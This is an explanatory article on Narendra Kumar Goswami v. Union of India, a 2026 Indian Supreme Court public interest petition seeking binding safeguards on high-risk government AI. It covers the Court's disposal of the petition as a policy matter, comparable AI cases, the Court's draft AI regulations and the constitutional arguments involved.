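# India's Supreme Court and the 2026 plea for safeguards on high-risk government AI

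## The petition, the hearing and the order

*Narendra Kumar Goswami v. Union of India* is a 2026 Supreme Court of India case about the government's use of artificial intelligence. Goswami, an advocate, petitioned the Court to impose binding safeguards on "high-risk" AI in welfare, policing, surveillance and content regulation. High-risk AI roughly means systems whose errors or misuse can seriously harm people's rights or their access to essentials. On 13 August 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana disposed of the petition, W.P.(C) No. 837/2026, without giving an opinion on its merits. They left Goswami's suggestions for the central government and the other respondents to consider.

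W.P.(C) stands for writ petition (civil). A writ is a court's formal order to a public authority. Article 32 of the Constitution lets people who allege that the State has violated fundamental rights go straight to the Supreme Court for a writ. "The State" here means public authority at any level, from a ministry in New Delhi to a village council. The person who complains must usually be the person who suffered, but since around 1980 the Court has relaxed this rule for public interest litigation (PIL), in which someone can bring a case on behalf of the public even if they have not been harmed themselves.

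Goswami's petition was a public interest litigation (PIL), and he argued it himself. The Supreme Court of India's *Daily Cause List* (2026), the official timetable of hearings, lists it as item 19 before the Chief Justice's bench on 13 August, among the fresh cases "for admission". At admission, the judges decide whether to take up a case. If they do, they normally issue notice to the government, which then has to file a reply, but Goswami's petition ended before that point.

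A writ petition ends with its prayers, the specific orders that the petitioner asks the court to make, which lawyers refer to by letter. A representation is a written request for a public authority to act, and anyone may send one without going to court. Goswami had already sent the Centre a representation about AI in February 2026, which mattered a good deal to how the judges dealt with him in August.

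### What Goswami asked for

Goswami's main prayer was for a declaration that the State violates the Constitution when it deploys AI in governance and surveillance with no statute behind it, no compulsory human oversight and no guaranteed right to an explanation. *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*, a report for the legal news site LiveLaw (Shrivastava, 2026), lists the four provisions he relied on: Article 14 (equality before the law), Article 19(1)(a) (freedom of speech), Article 19(1)(g) (freedom to carry on an occupation or trade) and Article 21 (life and personal liberty). Since Goswami's complaint was that no comprehensive statute governs the field, such a declaration would have immediately put many working systems in breach.

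He therefore asked, in the alternative, for a narrower declaration that judges could grant if they were unwilling to grant the first. Under it, any State AI system that produces "civil consequences" (effects on a person's rights, entitlements, livelihood or reputation) would have to meet minimum constitutional safeguards of legality, transparency, non-arbitrariness, proportionality, human oversight and effective remedy. The main declaration treats the lack of a general framework as itself the violation, whereas the alternative would have a court examine one system at a time. For example, a program that flags suspect pension claims might be upheld if it had a legal basis and if pensioners could learn of its use and get its mistakes corrected.

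Goswami also asked the Court to make the Centre set up a High-Powered Expert Committee, with some members nominated by the Supreme Court. The committee would have three months to write binding guidelines on AI ethics, data protection, openness about AI in surveillance and content moderation, compulsory impact assessments and bias audits, and "human-in-the-loop" oversight. Such oversight requires a named official to decide before a system's output takes effect. The guidelines would operate as law under Articles 141 and 142 until Parliament passed a law. Article 141 binds every court in India to the law declared by the Supreme Court, and Article 142 lets the Court make any order needed to do "complete justice" in a case before it. The Court has filled a legislative gap in this way before, most famously with its 1997 rules on sexual harassment at work in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan*.

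For the period before any guidelines or statute existed, Goswami sought an interim direction, that is, a temporary order. It would have stopped the Centre, its agencies and the state governments from deploying new high-risk AI, machine learning or automated decision-making systems, or substantially expanding them, where the systems had civil consequences for people's welfare benefits, livelihood, liberty, movement, privacy or speech, or in policing and surveillance. The bar was conditional. A government could go ahead if it ensured these safeguards:

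- public disclosure that the system exists and what it is for;
- an algorithmic impact assessment before deployment, meaning a structured study of whom the system may harm and what officials must do about it;
- an independent audit for bias or accuracy, "wherever feasible";
- a named human officer who answers for the final decision;
- notice and reasons to the person concerned before any adverse action;
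- meaningful review by a human being;
- a channel for grievances;
- restoration of what a person has lost through wrongful exclusion or another adverse result.

Under this prayer, systems already in use could continue at their existing scale, and new ones could start once officials had met the conditions, so it was not a request for a moratorium on government AI. The welfare cases best show what Goswami feared. The Free Press Journal, drawing on the Press Trust of India (PTI), the country's main news agency, mentions access to food, health benefits, wages, pensions, scholarships and subsidies.

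In a separate prayer, Goswami asked that the authorities carry out an impact assessment and an independent bias audit of every existing AI system used for welfare allocation, facial recognition, content moderation or predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it). They were to publish the results within six weeks, along with a complete inventory of the systems. The timetable looks hard to defend. If this deadline and the committee's both ran from the date of the Court's order, the assessments would have been due about seven weeks before the committee had to decide what an assessment must contain. Six weeks is also very little time for an outside auditor to gain access to even one large police or welfare system, let alone all of them.

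Prayer D, which Goswami chose to argue, was more modest. He asked the Court to direct the Centre to file an affidavit, a sworn written statement, disclosing all high-risk AI systems that Union ministries and agencies use or propose to use in welfare, policing, surveillance and content regulation. According to The Free Press Journal, the affidavit was to give each system's legal basis, vendor, purpose, use of data, safeguards, grievance mechanism and audit status. It would have overlapped with the inventory, but it would also have covered systems still being planned and left out everything run by the state governments, which are mainly responsible for policing under the Constitution.

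In the remaining major prayer, Goswami asked the Court to direct the Centre to take immediate steps towards a comprehensive statute on how the State develops and deploys AI. The statute was to be consistent with the guidelines that the Court was to have put in place.

### The hearing

The hearing was short. The bench sat at 10:30 a.m., and LiveLaw (2026) had reported the substance of the order by 11:23.

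At the outset, the judges said, "Tell us what can we do," according to the PTI account in The New Indian Express' *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026). Goswami replied that he was pressing prayer D. Pressing a prayer means asking the court to rule on it, and a petitioner who presses only one in effect puts the rest aside, at least for that day. It was a sensible choice because prayer D required less of the judges than anything else in the petition. They would only have had to make the Centre list on oath what AI it was using and planning to use, without declaring anything unconstitutional, stopping any deployment or writing any standard.

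The bench did not take up the narrower request. The Chief Justice called the petition very comprehensive and told Goswami to send it to the authorities as a representation. As Shrivastava quotes him, he said the Court could not address it because the issue was highly technical and the judges were "not the experts", and because it fell within "a policy domain", meaning a matter for the government or Parliament to decide. Both reasons fit the petition as a whole, which sought an expert committee and binding guidelines. They fit prayer D less easily, since a judge needs no technical expertise to order a ministry to name its software and vendors. Neither PTI nor LiveLaw reports a separate answer on the affidavit.

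The Chief Justice also remarked that the courts had already regulated their own use of AI, that the regulations were "very comprehensive", and that people could find them on the website. The Supreme Court's AI Committee had published a draft, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), and invited public comments until 20 June, less than eight weeks before the hearing. The draft's general principles begin with "human primacy". Goswami wanted something similar for ministries and police forces, but a court's power to make rules for the executive is much more contested than its power to make rules for its own staff.

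### The outcome, and how newspapers described it

The judges found that the issue was the formulation of suitable policy or regulations for AI and similar tools. They noted the February representation, which they thought explained the issues comprehensively. They then disposed of the writ petition "at this stage", expressing no opinion on the merits and, as Shrivastava quotes the order, "giving liberty to the respondents to consider the suggestions" with a view to appropriate measures. They allowed Goswami to supplement his representation by sending the respondents a copy of the petition. In LiveLaw's running report, the judges say that they "direct" the respondents to consider the representation. That wording is firmer, and the difference affects how much the government has to do.

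The Court granted none of the requests in the petition. It set up no committee, restrained no deployment and ordered no audit, inventory or affidavit. The judges did not decide Goswami's constitutional argument, so nobody can cite the order as authority that the government's use of AI is lawful or unlawful.

The Court disposed of the case, meaning that it closed the file, which a court can do with or without ruling for anyone. Headlines about the short order could therefore seem to contradict each other. An editor could fairly write that the Court had declined the case, or that it had asked the Centre to consider the suggestions, which was the only thing the judges told anybody to do. Shrivastava's headline for LiveLaw includes both points, while The New Indian Express and The Free Press Journal used "asks" and "consider". Deccan Chronicle ran the same PTI text under a stronger headline,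 *SC Pushes Authorities to Shape Clear AI Ethics Guidelines*. The judges did observe that the issues needed an appropriate policy or regulation, but "pushes" is a strong word for a request to consider one petitioner's suggestions.

### The petitioner and his other cases

Goswami, a member of the Bar Council of Uttar Pradesh, had already brought one AI petition before Justice Surya Kant. He filed W.P.(C) No. 300/2025 in May 2025, after deepfake videos of an army officer, Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, had circulated online. The signed order of 16 May 2025, *Narendra Kumar Goswami Versus Union of India & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2025), reproduces his prayers in full, and they are structured much like those of 2026. He sought a declaration that the failure to regulate deepfakes breached fundamental rights, and a five-member committee, supervised by the Court, to draft a model AI law within 90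 days. He also asked for interim labelling of all AI-generated content on social media, a national AI regulator headed by a retired Supreme Court judge, and rules within 60 days on watermarking and 24-hour takedowns. Finally, he wanted a cell at the Election Commission to approve, before they ran, political advertisements made with AI tools.

Justice Surya Kant, who was not yet Chief Justice, heard that petition with Justice N. Kotiswar Singh. They accepted that the issue was serious but observed that the Delhi High Court "has been hearing this issue for a couple of years", as quoted in Verdictum's *Supreme Court Dismisses PIL Alleging Circulation Of Deepfake Videos* (2025). So they sent Goswami to the High Court, left him free to seek to join a pending case there, *Chaitanya Rohilla v. Union of India*, and asked the court to hear him and consider his "valuable suggestions". Verdictum and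 ThePrint's *SC dismiss PIL alleging circulation of deepfake videos of Col Sofiya Qureshi* both called this a dismissal, but the signed order uses the term "disposed of".

The judges named no other court that was dealing with the question and sent Goswami to the government. They had done the same two days earlier, on 11 August 2026. Prokerala's *SC asks Centre to examine representation seeking safeguards against online threats* (2026) reports that the same three judges disposed of his petition for an emergency procedure to block individual web addresses that carry rape threats, people's private details or intimate deepfakes. Goswami asked them whether a woman's home address, posted with a rape threat at nine in the evening, would be allowed to stay online. They told him that he had highlighted the varieties of cybercrime very well, left detection and prevention to domain experts, and directed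 the authorities to look into a representation he had made in June. Jain's *Supreme Court Directs Union To Consider Plea Seeking Mechanism* (2026), published by LiveLaw, reports the same outcome. The Court listed another of his petitions for admission on 14 August (Supreme Court of India, 2026), and one more appears in the Supreme Court of India's *Daily Cause List* (2026) for 24 August.

Some of what happened on 13 August may therefore have had little to do with AI. The bench had before it a frequent petitioner with a long list of demands, no individual victim and a representation already on file, and it had just dealt with a similar petition of his in a similar way. The Court was willing to hear a different case about government AI. Hindustan Times' *SC to examine legality of facial recognition, biometric surveillance at Jantar Mantar* (2026), published the morning after Goswami's hearing,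 reports that the Court agreed to examine a petition about facial recognition at a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site. The petitioners there also want disclosure, including of the databases the authorities used and their agreements with vendors, a request similar to prayer D. But their request covers a single protest, at which they allege the authorities kept thousands of people under continuous biometric surveillance.

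## Why the Court called this a matter of policy

The Chief Justice gave his reasons in a few spoken sentences, and the order added little to them. Put together, the argument seems to run like this:

1. How the State should use AI is a highly technical question.
2. Judges are not experts on it.
3. It calls for a policy or a set of regulations.
4. Making policy and regulations is a job for the government or Parliament.
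5. Therefore the government should consider Goswami's suggestions before any court does.

The claims about expertise come from the hearing, but only the order has legal effect. The passages of the order that Shrivastava quotes rest only on the need for "appropriate policy and/or regulations". The order's words "at this stage" leave room for a later case, so the conclusion is about who should act first.

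The argument does not fully support its conclusion. Its premises justify turning away any request that calls for technical judgment or policymaking. They justify turning away the whole petition only if every prayer is of that kind, and prayer D, the one Goswami pressed, looks like an exception.

### Precedents for leaving policy alone

Decades of case law support the premise about who makes policy. In *Census Commissioner v. R. Krishnamurthy* (2014), the Supreme Court set aside a Madras High Court order that told the census authorities to count people by caste. The Centre had decided to record only whether people belonged to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups that the Constitution singles out for protection. The Supreme Court held that judges should not ask whether a policy is wise or whether someone could devise a better one, and that they may step in only if a policy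 is so capricious, unreasoned or arbitrary that it offends Article 14. The judgment left such changes to the government, and in 2025 the Centre decided of its own accord to count castes at the next census.

The Court had taken the same line in *BALCO Employees' Union v. Union of India* (2001), when workers challenged the privatisation of a state-owned aluminium company. It put the distinction most clearly in *Directorate of Film Festivals v. Gaurav Ashwin Jain* (2007), a dispute about the National Film Awards, where it said that courts review the legality of a policy, not its wisdom or soundness. The law was even less favourable to Goswami's request for steps towards a statute, because the Court had held in *Supreme Court Employees' Welfare Association v. Union of India* (1989) that no court can direct a legislature to enact a particular law.

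These precedents cover most of what Goswami wanted, but they do not fit his main complaint well. In the census, aluminium and film cases, the government had made a choice and the judges declined to second-guess it, whereas Goswami complained that there was no general framework. A government that decides to do without a special AI statute for now can fairly be said to have made a policy choice too. But whether a particular ministry or police force may lawfully run a particular system in the meantime is a separate question of legality, in the sense of the film awards case.

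### Expertise and the request for disclosure

Indian judges regularly decide cases about technical subjects such as patents, dams and pollution, and they can appoint experts when they lack the knowledge. They would need that help for some questions about government AI, such as what error rate to accept in facial recognition. In October 2021, in *Manohar Lal Sharma v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court appointed three technical experts, supervised by one of its retired judges, to investigate allegations by journalists and others that someone had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus on their phones.

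Goswami had also asked for an expert committee, so the judges' lack of expertise was, if anything, a reason to grant that request. But the Pegasus committee had to find out whether particular phones carried spyware, which is a question of fact, while Goswami's committee would have written binding rules for every government in India. The obstacle to his committee was therefore the premise that this was a matter of policy, and the point about expertise added little to it.

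Prayer D did not require a committee. Police forces already answer ordinary citizens' questions about their software under the Right to Information Act, 2005 (RTI), which lets people demand information from public authorities. A. A. Rahim, a member of Parliament whose petition was next on the Court's list that day, cites one such answer in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026). In that 2022 reply, the Delhi Police said that they treat a similarity score of 80% as a positive facial recognition match. An information officer supplied that figure, and the Court could have ordered an official to supply many more.

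Deciding which systems counted as high-risk would have taken some judgment, because the term has no settled meaning in Indian law. The judges could have avoided most of this difficulty by asking for a narrower set, such as every system that recommends stopping a benefit or identifies people by their faces.

The Chief Justice had better grounds for refusing prayer D than the ones he gave. Judges normally order an affidavit to get facts they need for a decision, and a list of systems would have had no use in the case if the bench was not going to rule on the constitutional argument. Goswami could also have sent RTI applications to ministries one by one. And the Centre would probably have objected on national security grounds to a disclosure order covering surveillance. It declined to file a detailed affidavit on that ground in the Pegasus case, and N. V. Ramana, then Chief Justice, later said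 in court that the government had not cooperated with the committee.

The point about the use of an affidavit is the strongest of these, but it is not conclusive, because disclosure can itself be the remedy. In *Union of India v. Association for Democratic Reforms* (2002), the Court held that voters have a right under Article 19(1)(a) to know the background of candidates. It told the Election Commission to collect sworn statements of candidates' criminal records, assets and education, although no statute required them. Goswami could have argued by analogy that people have a right to know which software helps decide whether they get a pension, though it is not known how the bench would have responded.

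### Rules that the Court has made itself

The premise that regulation belongs to the government or Parliament has well-known exceptions. One is *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan*, which the Court decided on 13 August 1997. The case followed the alleged gang rape of Bhanwari Devi, a village social worker who had tried to stop a child marriage. Women's groups petitioned the Court, pointing out that India had no statute on sexual harassment at work. The judges wrote guidelines themselves, drawing on a United Nations convention on discrimination against women that India had ratified. The guidelines defined sexual harassment and required employers to set up complaints committees, each headed by a woman and with women as at least half of its members. They had the force of law until Parliament passed an Act in 2013.

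Goswami's request for guidelines that would operate as law until Parliament acted follows this model closely. In *Vishaka*, however, the Centre had consented to the guidelines through its Solicitor General. In August 2026 the Court did not know what the Centre would accept, because it had not asked the Centre for a reply. The lack of consent is therefore a weak argument against Goswami, but a bench acting that morning would still have had far less basis for issuing guidelines than the bench of 1997 had.

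*PUCL v. Union of India*, a telephone-tapping case that the Court decided in December 1996, is a closer parallel on the facts. The Telegraph Act of 1885 let the government intercept messages, but the government had never made rules about procedure, so the Court supplied some. Except in urgent cases, only the home secretary of the Centre or of a state could authorise a tap. An authorisation lapsed after two months unless renewed and could not run beyond six, and a committee of officials had to review each one. The judges refused to require a judge's approval in advance, because they thought that was for the legislature or the government to introduce. So the Court can protect people against a surveillance power without designing a complete system for it.

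It has also been willing to get into technical detail. In *Paramvir Singh Saini v. Baljit Singh* (2020), a case about abuse in police custody, the judges ordered cameras with night vision and sound recording in every police station and said how long the police must keep the footage. As Rahim points out, they also required notices telling people about the cameras. But in September 2025, nearly five years after the judgment, the Court opened a case on its own initiative over police stations without working cameras.

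The most relevant precedent is perhaps *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, from April 2025, because it was about automated checks. Pragya Prasun, who had survived an acid attack, could not open a bank account because the bank's digital identity check required her to blink at a camera. Other petitioners included a man with a visual impairment. The Court held that access to digital services is part of the right to life under Article 21 and issued 20 directions to the authorities. The directions required them to allow alternatives to blinking as proof that an applicant is a live person, arrange regular accessibility audits by certified professionals, and provide for an official who could override an automated rejection. These safeguards for people who cannot pass a digital identity check are very similar to the audits and human review that Goswami wanted for everyone.

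The judges in *Pragya Prasun* could rely on two things that Goswami did not offer. The first was a statute, the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016, which already required the government to make services accessible, so the judges were mostly telling the authorities how to carry out an existing duty. The second was a group of petitioners whom a known system had turned away for a known reason, so the judges could see what had gone wrong and what would fix it.

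These arguments don't show that the Court should have written an AI code in 2026. Goswami's prayers covered four fields of government, the Centre and every state, and both old and new systems. Rules suited to a scholarship database would not necessarily suit a police camera. Parliament can take evidence, estimate costs, exempt small systems and correct its mistakes, whereas judges hear mainly from the parties and can revise their guidelines only when someone brings another case. Interim rules can also last a long time. The *Vishaka* guidelines filled a gap for almost sixteen years, and AI rules from 2010 would be of little use today. These objections, based on the separation of powers and the breadth of the petition, seem decisive against the expert committee and its binding guidelines, but much weaker against a modest order about one type of system or against prayer D.

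### The Court's own AI regulations

When the Chief Justice said that the courts had already regulated their own use of AI, he almost certainly meant the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*. Its 57 regulations would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, the lower courts, and tribunals and statutory commissions that decide disputes. They would cover administrative work such as scheduling as well as judging.

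Regulation 20 contains the bans. No judge could reach an outcome through an algorithm alone. Courts could not use AI to score the risk that an accused person will flee or reoffend, to assess bail or the credibility of witnesses, or to predict how a party will behave. They could not use an undisclosed or unexplainable system where it might materially affect someone's rights or liberty, or use AI to monitor people in court buildings unless a law specifically authorised it. The Chief Justice could relax most of the other regulations for a particular court or system, but nobody could relax these bans.

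The duties overlap heavily with Goswami's list:

- Before a court adopts a system, the body responsible must obtain an impact assessment covering its purpose, its training data, the risks of bias and error, and the procedures for redress.
- Each court must keep a register of its approved systems, with their purposes, vendors, assessments, audits and recorded incidents.
- Every system must undergo an audit at least once a year.
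- Courts must tell the parties when an AI tool materially helps with work that may affect their case.
- A party whom a prohibited use has harmed may apply to the court concerned for an order.

A court's register would contain much of what Goswami wanted from ministries under prayer D, but the draft makes its publication subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security. The draft is also weaker on audits. Goswami had asked for independent ones, but under the draft they would take place in-house, and no outside auditor could take away source code or data. In a commentary published by Chambers, the law firm S.S. Rana & Co. doubts that courts have the technical capacity to run such audits year after year. It also wants the regulations to require bias audits explicitly, because historical court data may carry existing disadvantages of caste, sex and language into any system trained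 on it.

The drafters also leaned towards using AI. One regulation creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and another is titled "Innovation over Restraint". Their deadlines were more realistic than Goswami's six weeks. They allowed six months just to settle the format of the impact assessment, and a year to review the systems that courts already use.

The Chief Justice spoke of the regulations as though they were in force, but the public record suggests they were not. The Supreme Court's AI Committee, a body of judges, issued the text on 3 June as a "preliminary draft". The Supreme Court of India's notice of 16 June, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), moved the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July, only 29 days before Goswami's hearing. An association of Supreme Court advocates was still urging caution on 18 July, according to LiveLaw's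 *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

Adoption by the AI Committee would not have been enough to bring the text into force either. Under regulation 1, it takes effect in the Supreme Court on a date that the Chief Justice of India announces in the official gazette. Each High Court's chief justice does the same for that court and the courts under it. No such announcement from before 13 August has come to light. Some High Courts did have their own rules by then. Kerala's, for example, prohibited the use of generative AI to draft judgments. But the commentary in Chambers says the High Court measures fall short of a comprehensive policy, so they are unlikely to be the "very comprehensive" regulations that the Chief Justice had in mind. His phrase "already well-regulated" was an overstatement.

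The draft bears on the argument about expertise because it shows that judges can produce detailed rules on AI when they take the time. But they did so through a committee, with consultation and a period for public comment, and for institutions that they run. The draft also gives seats on the body that would oversee AI in the courts to an official of MeitY, the Centre's electronics and IT ministry, and to specialists in cyber security and finance. This is consistent with the Chief Justice's view that a short hearing on a single advocate's petition is the wrong place to write rules for the executive. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a register of systems is too technical for judges to order.

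### How other AI petitions fared

The Court had turned away general petitions about AI before, and not always for the same reason. On 4 December 2025 the Chief Justice and Justice Bagchi heard *Aarati Sah v. Union of India*, in which an advocate sought a regulatory and licensing system for AI tools, especially those that can imitate real people in images, video and audio. LiveLaw's *Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that lawyers for Meta, the owner of Facebook, told the judges that MeitY had published draft rules on AI-generated content in October and was consulting on them. The judges found that the Centre was "effectively" addressing the issues, and disposed of the case. In Goswami's case they pointed to no comparable government work, only to the fact that he had written to the Centre in February.

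The next day the same two judges heard Kartikeya Rawal, who wanted safeguards against AI in the judicial system. His counsel said lower courts had begun citing Supreme Court precedents that did not exist. According to The Week's *SC declines PIL on regulating AI use in judiciary*, the Chief Justice accepted the concern but said the Court could deal with it better on its administrative side, through training and similar measures, and invited suggestions by email. Rawal withdrew the petition. The AI Committee published its draft almost exactly six months later. There is no evidence that Rawal's petition led to the draft, but in his case the Court itself took on the problem and did produce a response.

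The case closest to Goswami's came later. On 30 November 2026, Justices Bagchi and Mohana, who had both sat on Goswami's bench, heard Puneet Bhasin, an advocate who wanted people's thoughts and decisions protected from manipulation by social media platforms and AI. Roy quotes Justice Bagchi in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* as saying that it was "beyond our domain to work out a policy". Justice Bagchi also observed that any source of information, "be it an AI or a book", affects how a person thinks, which suggests he had some doubt about where the proposed right would end. The order called the issue one of "seminal importance" but said it was too complex for the Court and needed legislation. The judges therefore left it to the Centre "in the first instance" and directed the authorities to examine a representation Bhasin had sent in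 October.

Yet the bench gave Bhasin a brief legal answer on the request to declare "mental sovereignty" a fundamental right. It said that *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the 2017 judgment that recognised a right to privacy, already supplied the legal foundations. Goswami's request for a declaration received no answer on the law, although a bench could have dealt with it as briefly.

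A court can also treat the same problem very differently in a general petition and in a particular case. The judges left Rawal's complaint about invented precedents to training and administration. Less than three months later, on 27 February 2026, the Court decided *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court had relied on precedents made up by an AI tool. As Chambers recounts, the Supreme Court declared such reliance to be misconduct with legal consequences, not simply an error in the decision. Rawal had asked for roughly this kind of firmness. The difference was that the judges now had before them a ruling based on invented precedents.

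Some other cases fit this pattern. The Court ordered Telangana to recheck the ration cards it had cancelled with the help of software, and it has made orders to protect voters whom software had flagged. These disputes concerned identifiable people who stood to lose something. Petitioners who are not victims can also succeed, as the social activists and organisations that brought *Vishaka* did. But each successful case started from something that had happened, which gave the judges a way to limit their orders.

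### Facial recognition at Jantar Mantar

The best available test is Rahim's petition, W.P.(C) No. 973/2026. Rahim, who represents Kerala in the upper house of Parliament for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), filed it on 28 July, soon after the events he complained of. The Supreme Court listed it as item 20 on 13 August, directly after Goswami's, before the same three judges.

About 20 June, student and youth groups led by the Cockroach Janta Party had begun a sit-in and hunger strike at Jantar Mantar, with police permission. Rahim says more than 10,000 people were there at its peak. He alleges that the Delhi Police filmed them with fixed cameras, drones, body-worn cameras and personal phones, and ran the footage through facial recognition in a surveillance vehicle called "Ikshana". He also alleges that some officers wore "AjnaLens" smart spectacles that could do the same, and that others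 used a phone application, "Abhigyan", to check protesters' fingerprints against a national database. The police told the press that they had installed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits, linked to their own database. The papers Rahim attached include a Times of India report, published during the protest, that the police had identified 2,500 people with criminal records.

He argues that no statute permits any of this. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 allows the police to take measurements from people convicted of or arrested for an offence, those ordered to give security for good behaviour, and those in preventive detention. People who merely attend a lawful protest are in none of these groups. He also cites the telephone-tapping and police-camera judgments as cases in which the Court insisted on safeguards for surveillance.

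The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* and webindia123's *Supreme Court agrees to hear plea challenging facial recognition, biometric surveillance* (2026) both report that the Court agreed on Thursday 13 August to hear Rahim's petition and tagged it with others already before the Court, to be heard together. The other petitions concern the police response to the student protests and the legal action against demonstrators. No later order in Rahim's case has come to light, and it appears to be still pending.

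The two outcomes partly fit a rule that the Court hears concrete challenges and sends general ones to the government. Rahim named a place, a period of weeks, a police force, the devices and the companies that supplied them. He claims that the police acted without legal authority, and judges can decide that by reading ordinary legal materials such as the 2022 Act, without expertise in machine learning.

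But the comparison is imperfect. Other cases about the protest were already pending, so the easiest course was to join Rahim's to them, while Goswami's petition had no similar case to join. Rahim had a senior advocate, Menaka Guruswamy, and Goswami argued for himself. The judges have so far only agreed to hear Rahim's case, which commits them to little. Personal injury doesn't explain the difference either, since Rahim says he has no personal interest in the case and brings it for people too numerous to sue individually.

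Courts often want petitioners to approach the authorities before coming to them. Goswami had sent the authorities a representation in February, and the judges referred him back to it. Rahim states in his petition that he had not approached any statutory authority about his concerns, but the bench took up his case anyway. The February letter may have made Goswami's petition easier to dispose of, but it cannot have been essential, since the judges could have told him to write one.

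Rahim's petition is also broader than it looks. Besides orders about the data from Jantar Mantar, he wants the authorities to stop using facial recognition at all peaceful assemblies until a legislature authorises it or, failing that, to carry out a data protection impact assessment before each deployment. The Centre can object that both requests are matters of policy, as the Chief Justice told Goswami. Rahim's requests for disclosure are stronger, because the judges in this case would need the answers to decide whether the police had acted lawfully. These requests resemble prayer D but also cover the match threshold, the operating procedures of the police and, on affidavit, the data that the companies hold.

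## The constitutional argument against unregulated government AI

The judges disposed of Goswami's petition without reaching his legal argument. His prayers imply something like this:

1. Some of the AI systems that the State uses produce civil consequences.
2. Under Articles 14, 19(1)(a), 19(1)(g) and 21, decisions with civil consequences need a legal basis, must be non-arbitrary and proportionate, and must come with a hearing, reasons and a remedy.
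3. Systems that the State deploys without a statute, human oversight or a right to an explanation do not meet these requirements.
4. Therefore the State acts unconstitutionally when it deploys them.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The fullest recent discussion of civil consequences is in the Supreme Court's *State Bank of India versus Rajesh Agarwal* (2023), a case about bank loans. The Court took the term to cover loss of property, harm to civil liberties, material deprivation and non-financial damage, and quoted an earlier ruling that extends it to "everything that affects a citizen in his civil life". That clearly includes a program that leads officials to stop a pension, and Samagra Vedika, the Telangana software that links government databases to check whether families qualify for benefits.

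Even simple technology can have grave consequences. In *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, Chaudhary (2026) cites the case of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old who died of starvation in Jharkhand in 2017 after her family lost its ration card because it had not been linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. State officials blamed malaria for her death. Nothing suggests that AI played any part, since a rule requiring the link was enough to cancel the card.

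### What the Constitution requires

Article 14 requires the State to treat people equally before the law, and since the 1970s the Court has also read it as a ban on arbitrary State action. Article 19(1)(a) gives citizens freedom of speech and expression, which the Court has held to include a right to information. Article 19(1)(g) gives them the freedom to practise a profession or carry on a business. Article 21 allows the State to deprive a person of life or personal liberty only by a "procedure established by law", and the Court has gradually extended its protection to livelihood, reputation and privacy. *An Analysis of Puttaswamy* (Bhandari, Kak and colleagues, 2017) points out that these rights limit executive action as well as legislation. They therefore still apply when a ministry introduces an AI system without asking Parliament.

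The requirement of fair procedure goes back to *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978). The government had impounded Gandhi's passport and refused to tell her why. Until then, the State could largely satisfy Article 21 by following whatever procedure a statute laid down. The Court held that the procedure itself must be fair, just and reasonable, and that people must have a chance to be heard when a decision has civil consequences for them. But the judges left the order against Gandhi in place because the Attorney General promised her a hearing.

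*Rajesh Agarwal* is closer to the problem of government software. In 2016 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued directions on how banks should classify a loan account as fraudulent. The label shut the borrower out of bank finance for at least five years, but the directions did not mention a hearing. One company director learned of the label two years later, from a copy of the police report. Another reported finding out when investigators searched the family home.

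The Court likened the label to blacklisting and to "civil death". It held that violating natural justice, the rules on fair hearings, breaches Article 14, and that the label also infringed the borrower's rights under Article 19(1)(g). The Court left the directions in place but read the missing safeguards into them, requiring banks to give notice, hand over the audit report, let the borrower answer it, and give reasons for the decision.

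The Reserve Bank had asked for the deference judges usually show to economic policy. The Court accepted that the Reserve Bank could make the policy, but held that banks still had to carry it out by a fair process. By the same reasoning, a court can decide whether a pensioner must get notice before payments stop, even though the choice to use AI in welfare belongs to the Centre.

The Court returned to the subject in April 2026 in *State Bank of India versus Amit Iron Private Limited*. The ruling hurts Goswami's case by holding that borrowers have no right to a hearing in person, and that a detailed notice, at least 21 days to reply in writing and a reasoned order are enough. But it also helps him, because it holds that banks must normally supply the whole audit report. The body of the report contains the reasons for the auditor's conclusions, and a borrower cannot answer the conclusions without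 those reasons.

A risk score is a conclusion in this sense. If an officer stops a pension because a program has rated the claim 0.9 for risk of fraud, and tells the pensioner only that, the pensioner has less information for contesting the decision than the borrowers had. The analogy is imperfect because an auditor writes down reasons that a bank can photocopy, whereas a complex statistical model may produce a score without readable reasons. One could argue that an official who cannot find out the reasons shouldn't act on the score, but the Court has not yet said so.

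### Privacy, Aadhaar and secret orders

The requirement of a legal basis comes mainly from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 privacy judgment. According to LegalFly's *Case Summary Puttaswamy v Union of India*, Justice Chandrachud's opinion set three conditions for any State action that restricts privacy. A law, not just an executive instruction, must authorise the action, and the action must have a legitimate aim and be proportionate. In later cases, proportionality has meant that the measure serves the aim, that no equally effective but less intrusive measure exists, and that the benefit outweighs the harm to the right. Justice Kaul added a fourth condition, procedural guarantees against abuse.

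To run facial recognition on everyone at a railway station, the police need a law that covers the scanning, a purpose such as finding wanted persons, and some reason to think that a narrower search would not be enough. The test applies less obviously to a program that ranks scholarship applications using only the marks and incomes that students submitted for that purpose.

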